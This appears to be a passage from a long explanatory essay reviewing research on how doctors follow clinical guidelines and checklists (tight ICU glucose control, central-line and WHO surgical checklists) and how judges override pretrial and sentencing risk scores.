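*Local opinion leaders* (Flodgren, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) defines opinion leaders as people whom others see as credible and trustworthy. Opinion leaders have rarely improved practice as much elsewhere as they did in Ontario. Six of the first seven trials to measure their effect on professional practice found some improvement, but the result was both statistically significant and clinically important in only two.

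### Tight blood-sugar control

The Ontario guideline called for fewer caesareans, so doctors might have been reluctant to stop doing something rather than reluctant to accept evidence. Two intensive care trials help separate these explanations, because the first gave doctors a reason to start a treatment and the later one gave them a reason to stop it.

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar. In 2001 a trial at a single hospital in Leuven, Belgium, found that fewer surgical patients died if staff used insulin to keep blood sugar between 80 and 110 mg/dL, an approach called tight control. The danger of tight control is hypoglycaemia, when blood sugar falls too low. In 2009 NICE-SUGAR, a trial with 6,104 patients in several countries, found that tight control increased deaths.

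Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care*, followed 353,464 patients in 113 American units from 2001 to 2012. Before the Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients had blood sugar in the tight range. After the trial, that share grew by a relative 1.7% each quarter, which would have brought it to about 28% by early 2009. It did not change after NICE-SUGAR. Bejaimal, in *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence-based literature*, reports that it was 27.5% at the end of 2012.

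These figures probably understate how far doctors responded in 2009. Niven and colleagues classified patients by their most extreme reading on the first day, and some patients fall in the tight range without insulin, as many presumably did before 2001. The share with hypoglycaemia fell by 22.4% immediately after NICE-SUGAR, which suggests staff became more careful even if they kept the same target. Still, there was no sign that doctors in general moved away from tight control.

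Intensive care doctors had several reasons not to stop tight glucose control. The Gray Sheet's *Debate On Glucose Control Continues As NICE-SUGAR Results Come In* reported that experts advised against changing practice until further analyses were available. Tight control had also become a measure of hospital quality, according to the Society of Hospital Medicine's *ICU Glycemic Control*, so a hospital that dropped it could have scored worse. In *Keep calm and stop what you're doing* (2018), the intensive care specialist Hayley Gershengorn wrote that stopping "means admitting we were wrong before".

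But American units had been slow to start as well. Seven years after the Leuven trial, the share of patients in the tight range had risen by only about 10 percentage points. Kaukonen, Bailey and colleagues studied 49 units in Australia and New Zealand and found that none practised tight control in the two years before NICE-SUGAR or the two years after (*Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand before and after the NICE-SUGAR*, 2013). An audit of adherence in 2005 would have counted these units as failures, yet their patients were probably safer. Whatever their doctors' reasons, waiting for a larger trial was a defensible response to a result from one hospital.

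Habit explains this pattern better than a special reluctance to stop, since units in both regions mostly kept doing what they already did. As in Ontario, doctors' beliefs about their own practice were unreliable. Kaukonen and colleagues cite a German study in which 65% of units thought they used tight control for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but only 6% of the patients were in the tight range.

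### What changes practice on average

Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* reviewed 292 randomised trials published up to June 2020. It gives a better idea of what audits usually achieve than the disappointing result in Ontario. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and a quarter of the results were improvements of at least 8.6 points. The average was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2) when larger trials counted for more. If 60 of 100 patients were receiving the recommended care, an audit with that average effect would raise the number to about 66.

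Audits improved practice more where performance was poor to begin with. They also worked better when each doctor saw her own results next to those of the best performers, received a specific plan for improvement, and heard the results from a local colleague she already knew. In Ontario, departments discussed the results together, and the trial tested audits and opinion leaders separately. These patterns come mostly from comparisons between trials, so other differences between the trials may explain them.

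Doctors can also learn to stop providing care of little value. *Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 trials of ways to reduce such tests and treatments, most often unnecessary antibiotics. Audit and feedback alone reduced low-value care by about 13%, though the interval ran from a 25% reduction to no effect. Combined with education for doctors, it reduced such care by 23% (interval 13% to 32%). If 40 of 100 patients were getting a useless treatment, a 13% reduction would spare about five of them and a 23% reduction about nine. Audit therefore seems to do about as much to stop a practice as to encourage one, which is further evidence that doctors are not especially reluctant to stop.

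The evidence on computerised advice is more mixed. Davis and Taylor-Vaisey's *Translating guidelines into practice* reviewed studies up to 1996 and rated mailed guidelines as weak, audits as moderately effective and reminders as relatively strong. The trial of pop-up reminders about the Ottawa Ankle Rules fits that ranking. But Raudasoja and colleagues pooled four trials of education with computerised or other decision support and estimated a 16% reduction in low-value care, with an interval from a 55% reduction to a 37% increase. A reminder might have corrected what Ontario's obstetricians misremembered about the guideline, but it would not have reduced their fear of lawsuits or the convenience of a planned operation.

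### When doctors are right to doubt a guideline

Doctors who do not follow guidelines can reply that many do not deserve to be followed. Gordon Guyatt, a leading advocate of evidence-based medicine, told The Hospitalist that experts used to get together and make recommendations without a systematic process. Scott and Guyatt report in *Suggestions for improving guideline utility and trustworthiness* that only a third of 130 guidelines from American specialist societies between 2006 and 2011 met more than half of the Institute of Medicine's standards, including those on conflicts of interest and the use of evidence. Lomas accepts that doctors can be right to ignore a guideline if its summary of the research is unsound or does not suit local conditions.

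Guidelines also contradict one another and change over time. Cabana and colleagues list contradictory guidelines among the external barriers. The recommended blood sugar target in intensive care went from 80–110 mg/dL for surgical patients to below 150 for patients with severe sepsis, and then to below 180 for everyone. A doctor who followed each recommendation promptly would have changed her practice three times and, for some years, exposed her patients to a harmful treatment.

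Patients with several illnesses present a different problem, because most guidelines cover one disease at a time. For example, anti-inflammatory painkillers are a standard treatment for arthritis but can make heart failure worse. A doctor who withholds them from a patient with both conditions departs from the arthritis guideline for a specific reason that others can check, similar to the broken-leg exception.

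How far this reply excuses the Ontario obstetricians depends partly on later evidence. Lundgren and colleagues cite a review of 203 studies in which 1.34 women per 10,000 died with a planned repeat caesarean and 0.38 with a planned vaginal birth. Among babies, 5 per 10,000 died around the time of birth with a planned caesarean and 13 with a planned vaginal birth. For every 10,000 women who planned a vaginal birth instead of a caesarean, about one fewer woman and eight more babies would die. Lundgren and colleagues still consider vaginal birth reasonable for most of these women, because repeat caesareans also cause more serious complications for the mother. But a well-informed woman could choose either, so a high caesarean rate does not by itself show that doctors were wrong.

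That is a good argument for giving women the choice, but few of the obstetricians seem to have objected to the guideline for that reason. Most said they agreed with it and reported doing fewer caesareans than their hospitals recorded. Ontario's current standard, *Vaginal Birth After Caesarean* (Ontario Health, 2024), puts more weight on discussion with the patient. If a woman plans a repeat caesarean, her doctor or midwife should discuss whether a vaginal birth would be feasible if labour starts unexpectedly, and record the conversation.

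## Checklists for central lines and for surgery

Hospital records showed that Ontario's obstetricians had misjudged how closely they followed the caesarean guideline. A checklist should make such mistakes less likely, because it reminds staff of each step as they work and someone fills in a form to confirm that they took it. In the 2000s hospitals began using checklists to prevent infections from central lines and complications of surgery, two common kinds of harm. The first results were impressive, and governments soon made the surgical checklist compulsory.

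### The two checklists

A central line is a thin tube, or catheter, that ends in or near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood along it. Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, put the toll in American intensive care units at an estimated 80,000 infections and up to 28,000 deaths a year. Their checklist covered five practices that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already recommended:

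- Staff wash their hands, so that they do not carry bacteria to the line.
- The doctor wears a cap, mask, sterile gown and gloves, and covers the patient with a large sterile drape.
- Staff clean the skin with chlorhexidine, an antiseptic, before the needle goes in.
- The doctor avoids the vein in the groin if possible, because lines there are more prone to infection.
- Staff remove lines that patients no longer need, since the risk lasts as long as the line stays in.

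The World Health Organization (WHO) designed the surgical checklist. The team goes through its 19 items aloud at three points in an operation. The table condenses the version in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009).

| When | What the team confirms | Harm it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | Identity, operation, consent and marked site | Operating on the wrong person or body part |
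| | Known allergies | A dangerous reaction to a drug |
| | A working pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood | An unnoticed fall in oxygen |
| | Equipment and help for a difficult airway | Suffocation, or stomach contents in the lungs |
| | Intravenous lines, if heavy bleeding is possible | Delay in replacing lost blood |
| Before the first cut | Everyone's name and role | Staff keeping quiet about a problem |
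| | Identity, site and operation again | A mix-up since the first check |
| | Critical steps, expected blood loss and other concerns | A team unprepared for trouble |
| | Antibiotics within the past hour, if needed | Wound infection |
| | The right scans on display | Operating from memory or from the wrong images |
| Before the patient leaves | Counts of sponges, needles and instruments | An object left inside the patient |
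| | The recorded operation and specimen labels | Errors in later diagnosis and treatment |
| | Equipment faults and concerns about recovery | Repeated faults and poor aftercare |

Most of these items are reminders, but the briefing before the first cut can also give staff new information, for instance when a surgeon warns the anaesthetist to expect heavy bleeding.

### Michigan's intensive care units

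The Michigan project invited every hospital in the state with an adult intensive care unit. The 103 units that reported data had 85% of the state's intensive care beds. Each unit put the supplies for inserting a line in a single cart and appointed a doctor and a nurse to lead the work. Staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies, and discussed every day which lines could come out. Teams received regular reports of infections in their units. The researchers also asked chief executives to stock chlorhexidine. At the start, 19% of the hospitals included it in their central-line kits. Six weeks after the request, 64% kept it in their line carts.

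The researchers counted infections per 1,000 catheter-days (one catheter-day is one patient with a central line for one day). The mean rate fell from 7.7 before the project to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, and the median fell from 2.7 to 0. The median could reach 0 while infections continued because a typical unit had only about 450 catheter-days in three months. At a rate of 1.4, such a unit would average 0.63 infections a quarter and have none in about half of all quarters by chance. Using a statistical model, the team estimated an overall fall of 66% (95% confidence interval 50% to 77%).

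Pronovost and colleagues had no control group, because every unit wanted to take part and to choose its own starting date. Also, 48 of the 103 units supplied no baseline figures, mostly because they started at once. The missing figures do not seem to explain the result, since the fall in infections was even larger in the 53 units with complete data. Later controlled studies also support a real effect. Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, cite a randomised trial elsewhere in which hospitals using the programme reduced infections faster than the existing trend.

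Nobody on the Michigan team watched doctors insert lines, because the project could not afford it. The study is therefore good evidence that infections fell, but it provides no evidence about how often staff went through the checklist or how much the checklist contributed to the drop.

### Eight hospitals and the surgical checklist

Haynes and colleagues tested the WHO checklist in 2007 and 2008 at hospitals in Toronto, New Delhi, Amman, Auckland, Manila, London, Seattle and Ifakara, Tanzania. They followed 3,733 surgical patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. Major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients, and deaths fell from 1.5% (fewer than 60) to 0.8% (just over 30). In the four hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance.

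The team also recorded whether staff took six of the safety steps, such as checking the airway and counting sponges. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. But the hospitals where complications fell were not always those where staff took more of the steps, as these four show.

| Hospital | All six steps, before and after | Antibiotics on time, before and after | Complications, before and after |
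|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 (rich country) | 94%, 94% | 98%, 97% | 11.6%, 7.0% |
| Site 4 (rich country) | 67%, 64% | 80%, 82% | 7.5%, 5.5% |
| Site 5 (poorer country) | 0%, 0% | 30%, 96% | 21.4%, 5.5% |
| Site 7 (poorer country) | 47%, 92% | 43%, 92% | 12.4%, 8.0% |

Most of the gain at site 5 was a fall in wound infections, from 20.5% to 3.6%, and the obvious cause is that nearly all patients began to get antibiotics on time. The gain at site 1 is harder to explain because its staff were already taking the six steps. It must have come from something else, such as better teamwork, extra care while researchers were studying them, or a change unrelated to the checklist. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how well teams carried out the introductions and briefings.

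As in the eight-hospital study of the Leeds program, other changes may have contributed to the before-and-after difference. Haynes and colleagues kept the study under a year to limit the effect of long-term trends, and found that the results held whether or not an observer was in the room. But staff who were not being observed still knew about the study, and each hospital had a local leader who had just learned where its practice was weak.

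### Ontario's mandate

Governments began adopting the surgical checklist without waiting for stronger evidence. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Surgical safety checklist drops deaths and complications by more than one third* (2009), Britain, Ireland, Jordan and the Philippines had already set up national programmes when the results appeared in January 2009. The surgeon Atul Gawande, who led the research, said there should be "no time wasted". That month England's National Patient Safety Agency issued an alert about the checklist. *WHO Surgical Checklist and Its Practical Application in Plastic Surgery* records that all hospitals in England and Wales had until February 2010 to comply.

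From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist, and they reported using it in nearly all operations. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals. It covered 109,341 operations before and 106,360 after, more than any of the other 12 studies in a later review, *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but both changes could be due to chance.

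The confidence interval for deaths ran from about a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. Ontario's hospitals therefore did not repeat the halving of deaths in the WHO study, but they may have achieved a smaller, worthwhile reduction. A 20% reduction would have saved about 150 lives in those three months.

Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety pioneer, argued in an editorial published with the study that Ontario's teams had probably not really used the checklist. Neither he nor Urbach had observed them, but researchers who watched operations elsewhere found what he suspected. For *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Shauna Levy and colleagues observed 142 operations at a children's hospital in Texas. The hospital's records showed that staff had completed the part before the first cut every time. The researchers never saw them carry out all of it, and on average staff covered four of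 its 13 points. For *Measuring variation in use of the WHO surgical safety checklist in the operating room* (2015), Stephanie Russ and colleagues watched teams in English hospitals, where the checklist had been compulsory for years. Teams covered about two-thirds of the items on average. Someone who should have been there was absent in more than 40% of cases, and the team did not stop and concentrate on the checks in more than 70%.

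Suppose the checklist prevents 47% of deaths when a surgical team carries it out properly, as the WHO results suggest, and Ontario's teams did so in one operation out of five. Deaths would fall by about 9%, which is close to what Urbach and his colleagues recorded. But deaths would fall by the same amount if every team carried out the checklist properly and it prevented only 9% of deaths. We can't tell from the Ontario figures which explanation is right, because the only measure of use was the hospitals' own reports.

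### Matching Michigan

Matching Michigan, England's attempt to repeat the Michigan result, ran from 2009 to 2011 in almost all of the country's intensive care units. In adult units, infections fell by 60%, from 3.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.48, close to the 1.4 Michigan had reached.

Most of the improvement would probably have happened without the programme, although a simple before-and-after comparison would have counted it as a success. The units joined in four groups at different times, and each new group started with an infection rate close to the one the previous group had reached by then. Infections that patients caught before arriving in intensive care fell at the same pace, although the programme did not address them. English hospitals had faced pressure to reduce infections since 2001, and most of the recommended practices had been government policy since 2007. The programme may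 have done more than these comparisons suggest, because units waiting to join could already read its published advice.

Dixon-Woods and colleagues spent about 910 hours in 19 intensive care units, 17 of which were taking part in the programme. Staff in one unit credited it with transforming their practice, and staff in five said it had strengthened work they had already begun. In the other 11 it changed little. Staff in only eight of the 17 realised that someone was meant to go through the checklist while the doctor inserted the line, instead of filling it in afterwards. Only two units consistently used it that way.

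Yet the observers mostly saw good hygiene. Doctors routinely cleaned the skin with chlorhexidine, and staff washed their hands consistently. Many English intensive care units neglected the checklist but did most of what it recommended, whereas staff in the Texas operating rooms filled in the forms without completing the checks.

Practice was not good everywhere. One junior doctor described inserting lines with gloves as the only protective clothing, because a senior doctor did it that way and would not allow anything else. The unit that changed most had found that its infection rate was unexpectedly high. Its senior doctors then had nurses watch them insert lines and encouraged the nurses to interrupt if they saw a mistake.

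Dixon-Woods and leaders of the Michigan project had earlier proposed that it succeeded because frequent contact between units created shared standards, staff came to see infections as a problem they could solve, and infection figures put pressure on units that lagged behind. *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare* credits this work with correcting the myth that a "simple checklist" was responsible. Matching Michigan had few of these features. Many doctors resented a programme run by a government agency, and in one unit somebody crossed out the title on the programme's file and wrote "Exceeding Michigan". Each group of units met for only two training events, and few people joined the later conference calls.

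This account helps explain why English staff showed little enthusiasm, but it explains Michigan's lower infection rates less convincingly. Dixon-Woods and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had studied the Michigan units from the inside while the project was running. England also reached almost the same infection rate without the close community that supposedly lowered Michigan's. A simpler explanation for the programme's small effect in England is that units there had already made many of the improvements it recommended.

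### Whether the first results were too good

Urbach and the surgeon Justin Dimick took the other side in a 2019 *BMJ* debate with Haynes and Gawande, arguing that the first studies exaggerated what checklists can do. Matching Michigan supports their argument about method, because it shows that harm can fall sharply after a programme starts without the programme having caused most of the fall. If England had trained all its units on the same day and measured nothing else, the programme would have appeared to repeat Michigan's success.

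*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 smaller studies of the surgical checklist, which had mixed results. In a British study of 965 orthopaedic operations, complications fell from 8.5% to 7.6% and deaths from 1.9% to 1.6%, but both differences could be due to chance. An American study of 6,935 operations found a large fall in wound infections after bowel surgery, from 24.1% to 11.5%, but hardly any change across all operations. With so many types of surgery compared, one may show a large change by chance.

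Better-designed studies suggest that the checklist has an effect. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (2015), by Arvid Haugen and colleagues, reports a trial that introduced it to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals one after another, in random order. This stepped-wedge design let the researchers compare specialties that had started with those still waiting, and so allow for improvement that was happening anyway. Complications occurred in 19.9% of operations without the checklist and 11.5% with it. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, which could be due to chance. The trial is the strongest evidence that the checklist can prevent complications, although both hospitals had researchers on hand to support the change, and most hospitals do not.

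Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe South Carolina's voluntary twelve-part surgical checklist programme, for which each hospital formed a team of clinical and executive leaders. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2017 that the death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% at the 14 hospitals that completed the programme between 2010 and 2013, but rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the state's 44 other hospitals. Trends in the two groups had been similar before the programme. However, most of the state's hospitals did not finish it, and those that did may also be better at improving in other ways.

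*Reducing surgical mortality in Scotland by use of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (George Ramsay and colleagues, 2019) examined 6.8 million surgical admissions from 2000 to 2014. Deaths had barely changed before hospitals introduced the checklist. They fell fastest while hospitals were introducing it, and the researchers estimated a reduction of about 37%. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general change in Scottish hospitals is an unlikely explanation. However, a national safety programme was changing other parts of surgical care in the same years, so the checklist may not account for the whole reduction.

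These studies support the claim that the surgical checklist helps patients when hospitals prepare their teams to use it, but they give less support to the claim that it halves deaths. The randomised trial could not confirm any effect on deaths, and the larger studies that found one cannot separate the effect of the checklist from that of the effort to introduce it. Leape was probably right that poor use explains part of Ontario's result, but his argument could explain away any failure of the checklist. To test it, researchers have to judge how well teams use the checklist before they know the patients' outcomes.

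Comparing patients whose teams completed a checklist with patients whose teams did not is a poor way to measure the checklist's effect. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist*, a national survey in Ethiopia, linked use of the checklist to fewer deaths but not to significantly fewer wound infections. But hospitals that use the checklist may be better run, and teams may skip it when a patient is close to death. For example, *Compliance and completeness of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist*, an audit at a neurosurgical centre in Nepal published in 2026, found that staff had left the checklist blank in 38% of emergency operations. Emergency patients are more likely to die whatever the team does.

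### Recorded and real compliance

Unlike many guidelines, the surgical checklist reached almost every operating room in England and Ontario within a few years. A mandate can achieve this because an inspector can easily check whether a form is complete. Checking whether the team stopped to listen is much harder, and the people who do the work usually fill in the form themselves. A hospital that has reported 99% compliance can record almost no improvement, even if its teams begin to take the briefing seriously.

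Pressure from managers to fill in checklists can make the records less informative. A senior nurse told Dixon-Woods and colleagues that emails demanding missing data had reduced the work to ticking boxes, and that people had lost interest in how doctors inserted lines. The hospital in Nepal, by contrast, learned from its blank forms that staff were skipping checks in emergencies.

Counting infections instead of forms avoids part of the problem, but the counts still depend on the people who produce them. The Health Foundation's *Lining Up* (2013) reports that English units collected and interpreted their infection data so differently that comparisons between hospitals were unreliable, and it urges caution about attaching penalties to the figures. The 17 units that took part in a data check sent from about 5 to 40 blood samples per 100 patient-days to be tested for bacteria, and a unit that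 tests less will find fewer infections. Running Hospital's *Artless rather than artful variability* (2013) stresses that deliberate cheating did not cause the differences. England later set up a standard national system for counting these infections, and *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* (2025) presents its first six years of results.

*Implementation of World Health Organization behaviorally anchored rating scale and checklist utilization* describes the use of a separate scale for surgery, with which observers rate how a team behaves during the checklist. Observation takes more work than counting forms, and the ratings probably overstate everyday performance because people may behave better when someone is watching. But observers can distinguish a team that discusses the risks from one that reads them out while the surgeon is washing her hands.

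Whether staff were wrong to neglect the checklists depends on what they did instead. An intensive care unit with good hygiene and an accurately measured low infection rate lost little by leaving the form until later. Other English units had less excuse, because they dismissed high infection rates as bad data or trusted low rates they hadn't measured properly. Surgical teams that ticked boxes for checks they had skipped hid any disagreement with the checklist. A surgeon who thinks introductions are a waste of time may be right about a team that has worked together for years. If she leaves the box empty and gives her reason, her hospital can see that she skipped the check, compare the results and perhaps drop the item.

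## Judges and hiring managers who may override a score

Court records contain both the recommendation and the decision, so a judge who rejects a risk score cannot hide it as easily as a surgical team can hide a skipped check by ticking the box. Economists have used these records, and similar ones from companies that test job applicants, to measure how often people override a score and whether the results were better or worse when they did.

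### What a pretrial score tells a judge

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial. She can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, require a deposit (cash bail), or order detention. A pretrial risk score is an actuarial formula that predicts whether a released defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial.

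*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes the score that judges used in a large mid-Atlantic city. Defendants get points for age, earlier arrests and convictions, pending charges, and being on parole or probation. The city converts the points into two grades from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The recommendation is to detain defendants who get a 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of cases, and to release everyone else, usually with check-ins.

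The judge also receives facts that the formula doesn't use. One defendant scored 5 for risk of missing court and 4 for risk of a new arrest, so the algorithm recommended release with in-person check-ins. But according to the same report, the defendant was homeless, showed evidence of mental illness, had a charge of endangering children, and was already on release for similar charges. A pretrial officer advised the judge to override the recommendation. Judges in this city usually decide from the report alone, before a video hearing that generally lasts less than five minutes.

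### Kentucky and Virginia

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score in bail decisions and made release without cash bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), the economist and legal scholar Megan Stevenson examined more than a million Kentucky cases. Judges noticeably changed the kinds of bail they set after the law, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly, presumably because many who no longer had to pay bail would have paid it. Judges then gradually returned to their old habits. The small rise in releases was accompanied by more missed court dates and new arrests. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention once she accounted for differing regional trends.

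Recommendations can affect decisions independently of the information in the score. The economist Alex Albright compared Kentucky cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and estimated that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that a recommendation makes mistakes less damaging to judges, who can point to the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime.

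Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. For nonviolent offenders with low scores, the guidelines recommended an alternative to jail or prison. For sex offenders, a high score raised the top of the recommended sentence range. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared offenders just above and below each cut-off, who differed little except in the recommendation. Nonviolent offenders just below the cut-off were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Sex offenders just above their cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below it, and their sentences were 34% longer.

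The scores influenced judges, but fewer than half of the nonviolent offenders recommended for an alternative to custody received one. Overall, incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not change, because harsher sentences for people with high scores offset the lenient ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges lock up the right people. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

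Part of the reason was that judges were more lenient with young offenders than the scores recommended. Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending and adds heavily to the score, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After Virginia introduced the scores, offenders under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. In the final version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that following the recommendations strictly would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

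Racial disparities did not measurably change statewide, although the data could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. Disparities grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high score.

Statewide averages also hide large differences between judges. *Judging Risk*, another study of Virginia, found that some judges used the scores far more than others, and its survey found that judges disagreed about whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published an account of interviews with 23 judges and other officials about Pennsylvania's sentencing tool. Judges routinely ignored the tool and called it "useless" and "boring", and some interviewees did not know that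 their courts were supposed to use it.

### Defendants who were never released

This evidence does not establish whether judges were wrong to override the scores. A detained defendant cannot miss court or commit a crime outside jail, so nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released. If judges detain the people who are in fact dangerous, the records of released defendants will cover only the safer ones, and a formula built from those records will underestimate the danger of the people detained.

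Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found a partial way round the problem of not knowing what detained defendants would have done if released. They studied New York City, where courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The researchers can have an algorithm pick the ten riskiest of the lenient judges' 90 for detention, then compare how the remaining 80 behaved with how the strict judges' 80 behaved. Everyone in both groups was actually released, so their outcomes are on record and the researchers don't have to guess what a detained person would have done.

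The algorithm chose better than the strict judges. It also identified defendants whom judges should probably have worried about. Judges released nearly half of the 1% it rated riskiest, and 56% of those released missed court. In a simulation where the algorithm re-ranked everyone, it could have cut failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing failures. "Failure" here mainly means missing court, the only risk that New York law tells judges to consider.

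Those two large figures are less certain than the comparison of strict and lenient judges. To re-rank everyone, the researchers had to use released defendants with similar records to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved. If a judge had detained a man because of something the records omit, such as a threat he made in court, the estimate of his risk would be too low. The simulation also assumes that the algorithm replaces the judge. Stevenson and Doleac point out that most studies predicting large gains from algorithms make this assumption, whereas in real courts the judge still decides and may not follow the algorithm.

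### Sixty-two bail judges and their overrides

Angelova and her colleagues studied judges who saw the recommendation. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will see more of them miss court or be arrested again, even if she ranks defendants perfectly. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a rule that released the same share of defendants but chose them by score. To estimate how the defendants chosen by the rule would have behaved, they again used the nearly random assignment of cases. They plotted each judge's release rate against the share of her released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, drew a line through the points, and extended it to a judge who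 releases everyone. They estimated that this share would be 14.7% if all defendants were released. They then did the same for defendants below each cut-off to estimate the rule's results at each release rate. Among defendants the rule recommended releasing, for example, the estimate was 13.8%.

The judges' overrides raised the rate of trouble by an average of 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the mean. Nine in ten judges did worse than the rule, and the paper reports that nearly 70% would have done better by choosing at random. The comparison with random choice is less certain than the comparison with the rule. Random choice would produce the rate for all defendants, 14.7%, with a margin of error of about two points either way, and the judges' average of about 16% is within that margin. The rule's expected rate is 13.8%, with a margin of about 1.6 points, so the judges' average is outside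 it.

But one judge in ten did better than the rule. The researchers built models that imitated the judges' decisions from recorded facts. The weaker judges did worse than the models of themselves, as Goldberg's clinicians had, but the better judges did better than theirs, which suggests that they used helpful information the formula lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave much more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, and much less to demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar experience and politics, although far fewer of the better judges had worked in law enforcement. The better judges also ordered treatment or counselling more often. If that kept some defendants out of trouble, part of the judges' advantage came from helping defendants rather than from predicting their behaviour.

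The weaker judges reacted to events that carried little information. After hearing the case of a different defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained many more low-risk people, with no detectable drop in misconduct among those they released.

The city could not reliably tell which judges were best, so it had no dependable way to let only them override, though that would make sense. Each judge had about 610 cases and 110 overrides on average, and the researchers warn that their estimates for single judges are mostly too imprecise to use.

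Other experts have also overridden guidelines and scores, with mixed success. Angelova and colleagues cite a study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in which most of doctors' departures from the guidelines had no measurable justification. Workers at a child-abuse hotline did better. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied what happened when a software fault showed these workers some wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They must have noticed that the wrong scores did not fit the rest of the file. A wrong score that clashes with the facts is easier to catch than a correct score that leaves one fact out. The result therefore supports keeping a person in charge to catch faults more than it supports trusting that person to improve on a working formula.

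### The trial in Dane County

Between 2017 and 2019, Kosuke Imai, James Greiner and their colleagues used case numbers to randomise whether judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial score, together with a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reported that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' behaviour. There were hints that it made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores.

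A later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), asked whether the PSA reduced judges' mistakes. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying. She made a mistake if she gave a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble, or demanded cash from someone who would have behaved anyway. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, but randomisation makes it possible to work out how its frequency changes. Suppose there are 1,000 cases in each group:

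- Without the score, judges demand cash from 250 people, and 150 of those with signature bonds get into trouble.
- With the score, judges demand cash from 230 people, and 160 of those with signature bonds get into trouble.

Both groups contain about the same number of people who would get into trouble on a signature bond. If ten more of them received one, ten fewer faced cash bail. In total, 20 fewer people faced cash bail, so the other ten must have been people who would have stayed out of trouble. The score would have caused ten more mistaken signature bonds and prevented ten mistaken demands for cash bail.

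In the real data, the PSA did not make judges' decisions more accurate. The researchers could estimate only a range for how accurate the PSA would have been alone, because judges in both groups had required cash bail from some people for whom the PSA would have recommended release without it. Even so, the PSA alone generally did worse than the judges, whether or not they had its help. It also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white defendants than for white ones.

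This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city, because the comparisons were different. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed and tested whether the judges or the score ranked defendants better. The Dane County analysis compared the judges' decisions with the PSA's recommendations at the existing cut-offs. A score that ranks people well can still produce many mistakes if the county sets the cut-off too low and demands cash from too many people. The judges also had different information. In Dane County they had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and a defence lawyer sometimes told them about the defendant's job and family. The mid-Atlantic judges usually decided before hearing from anyone.

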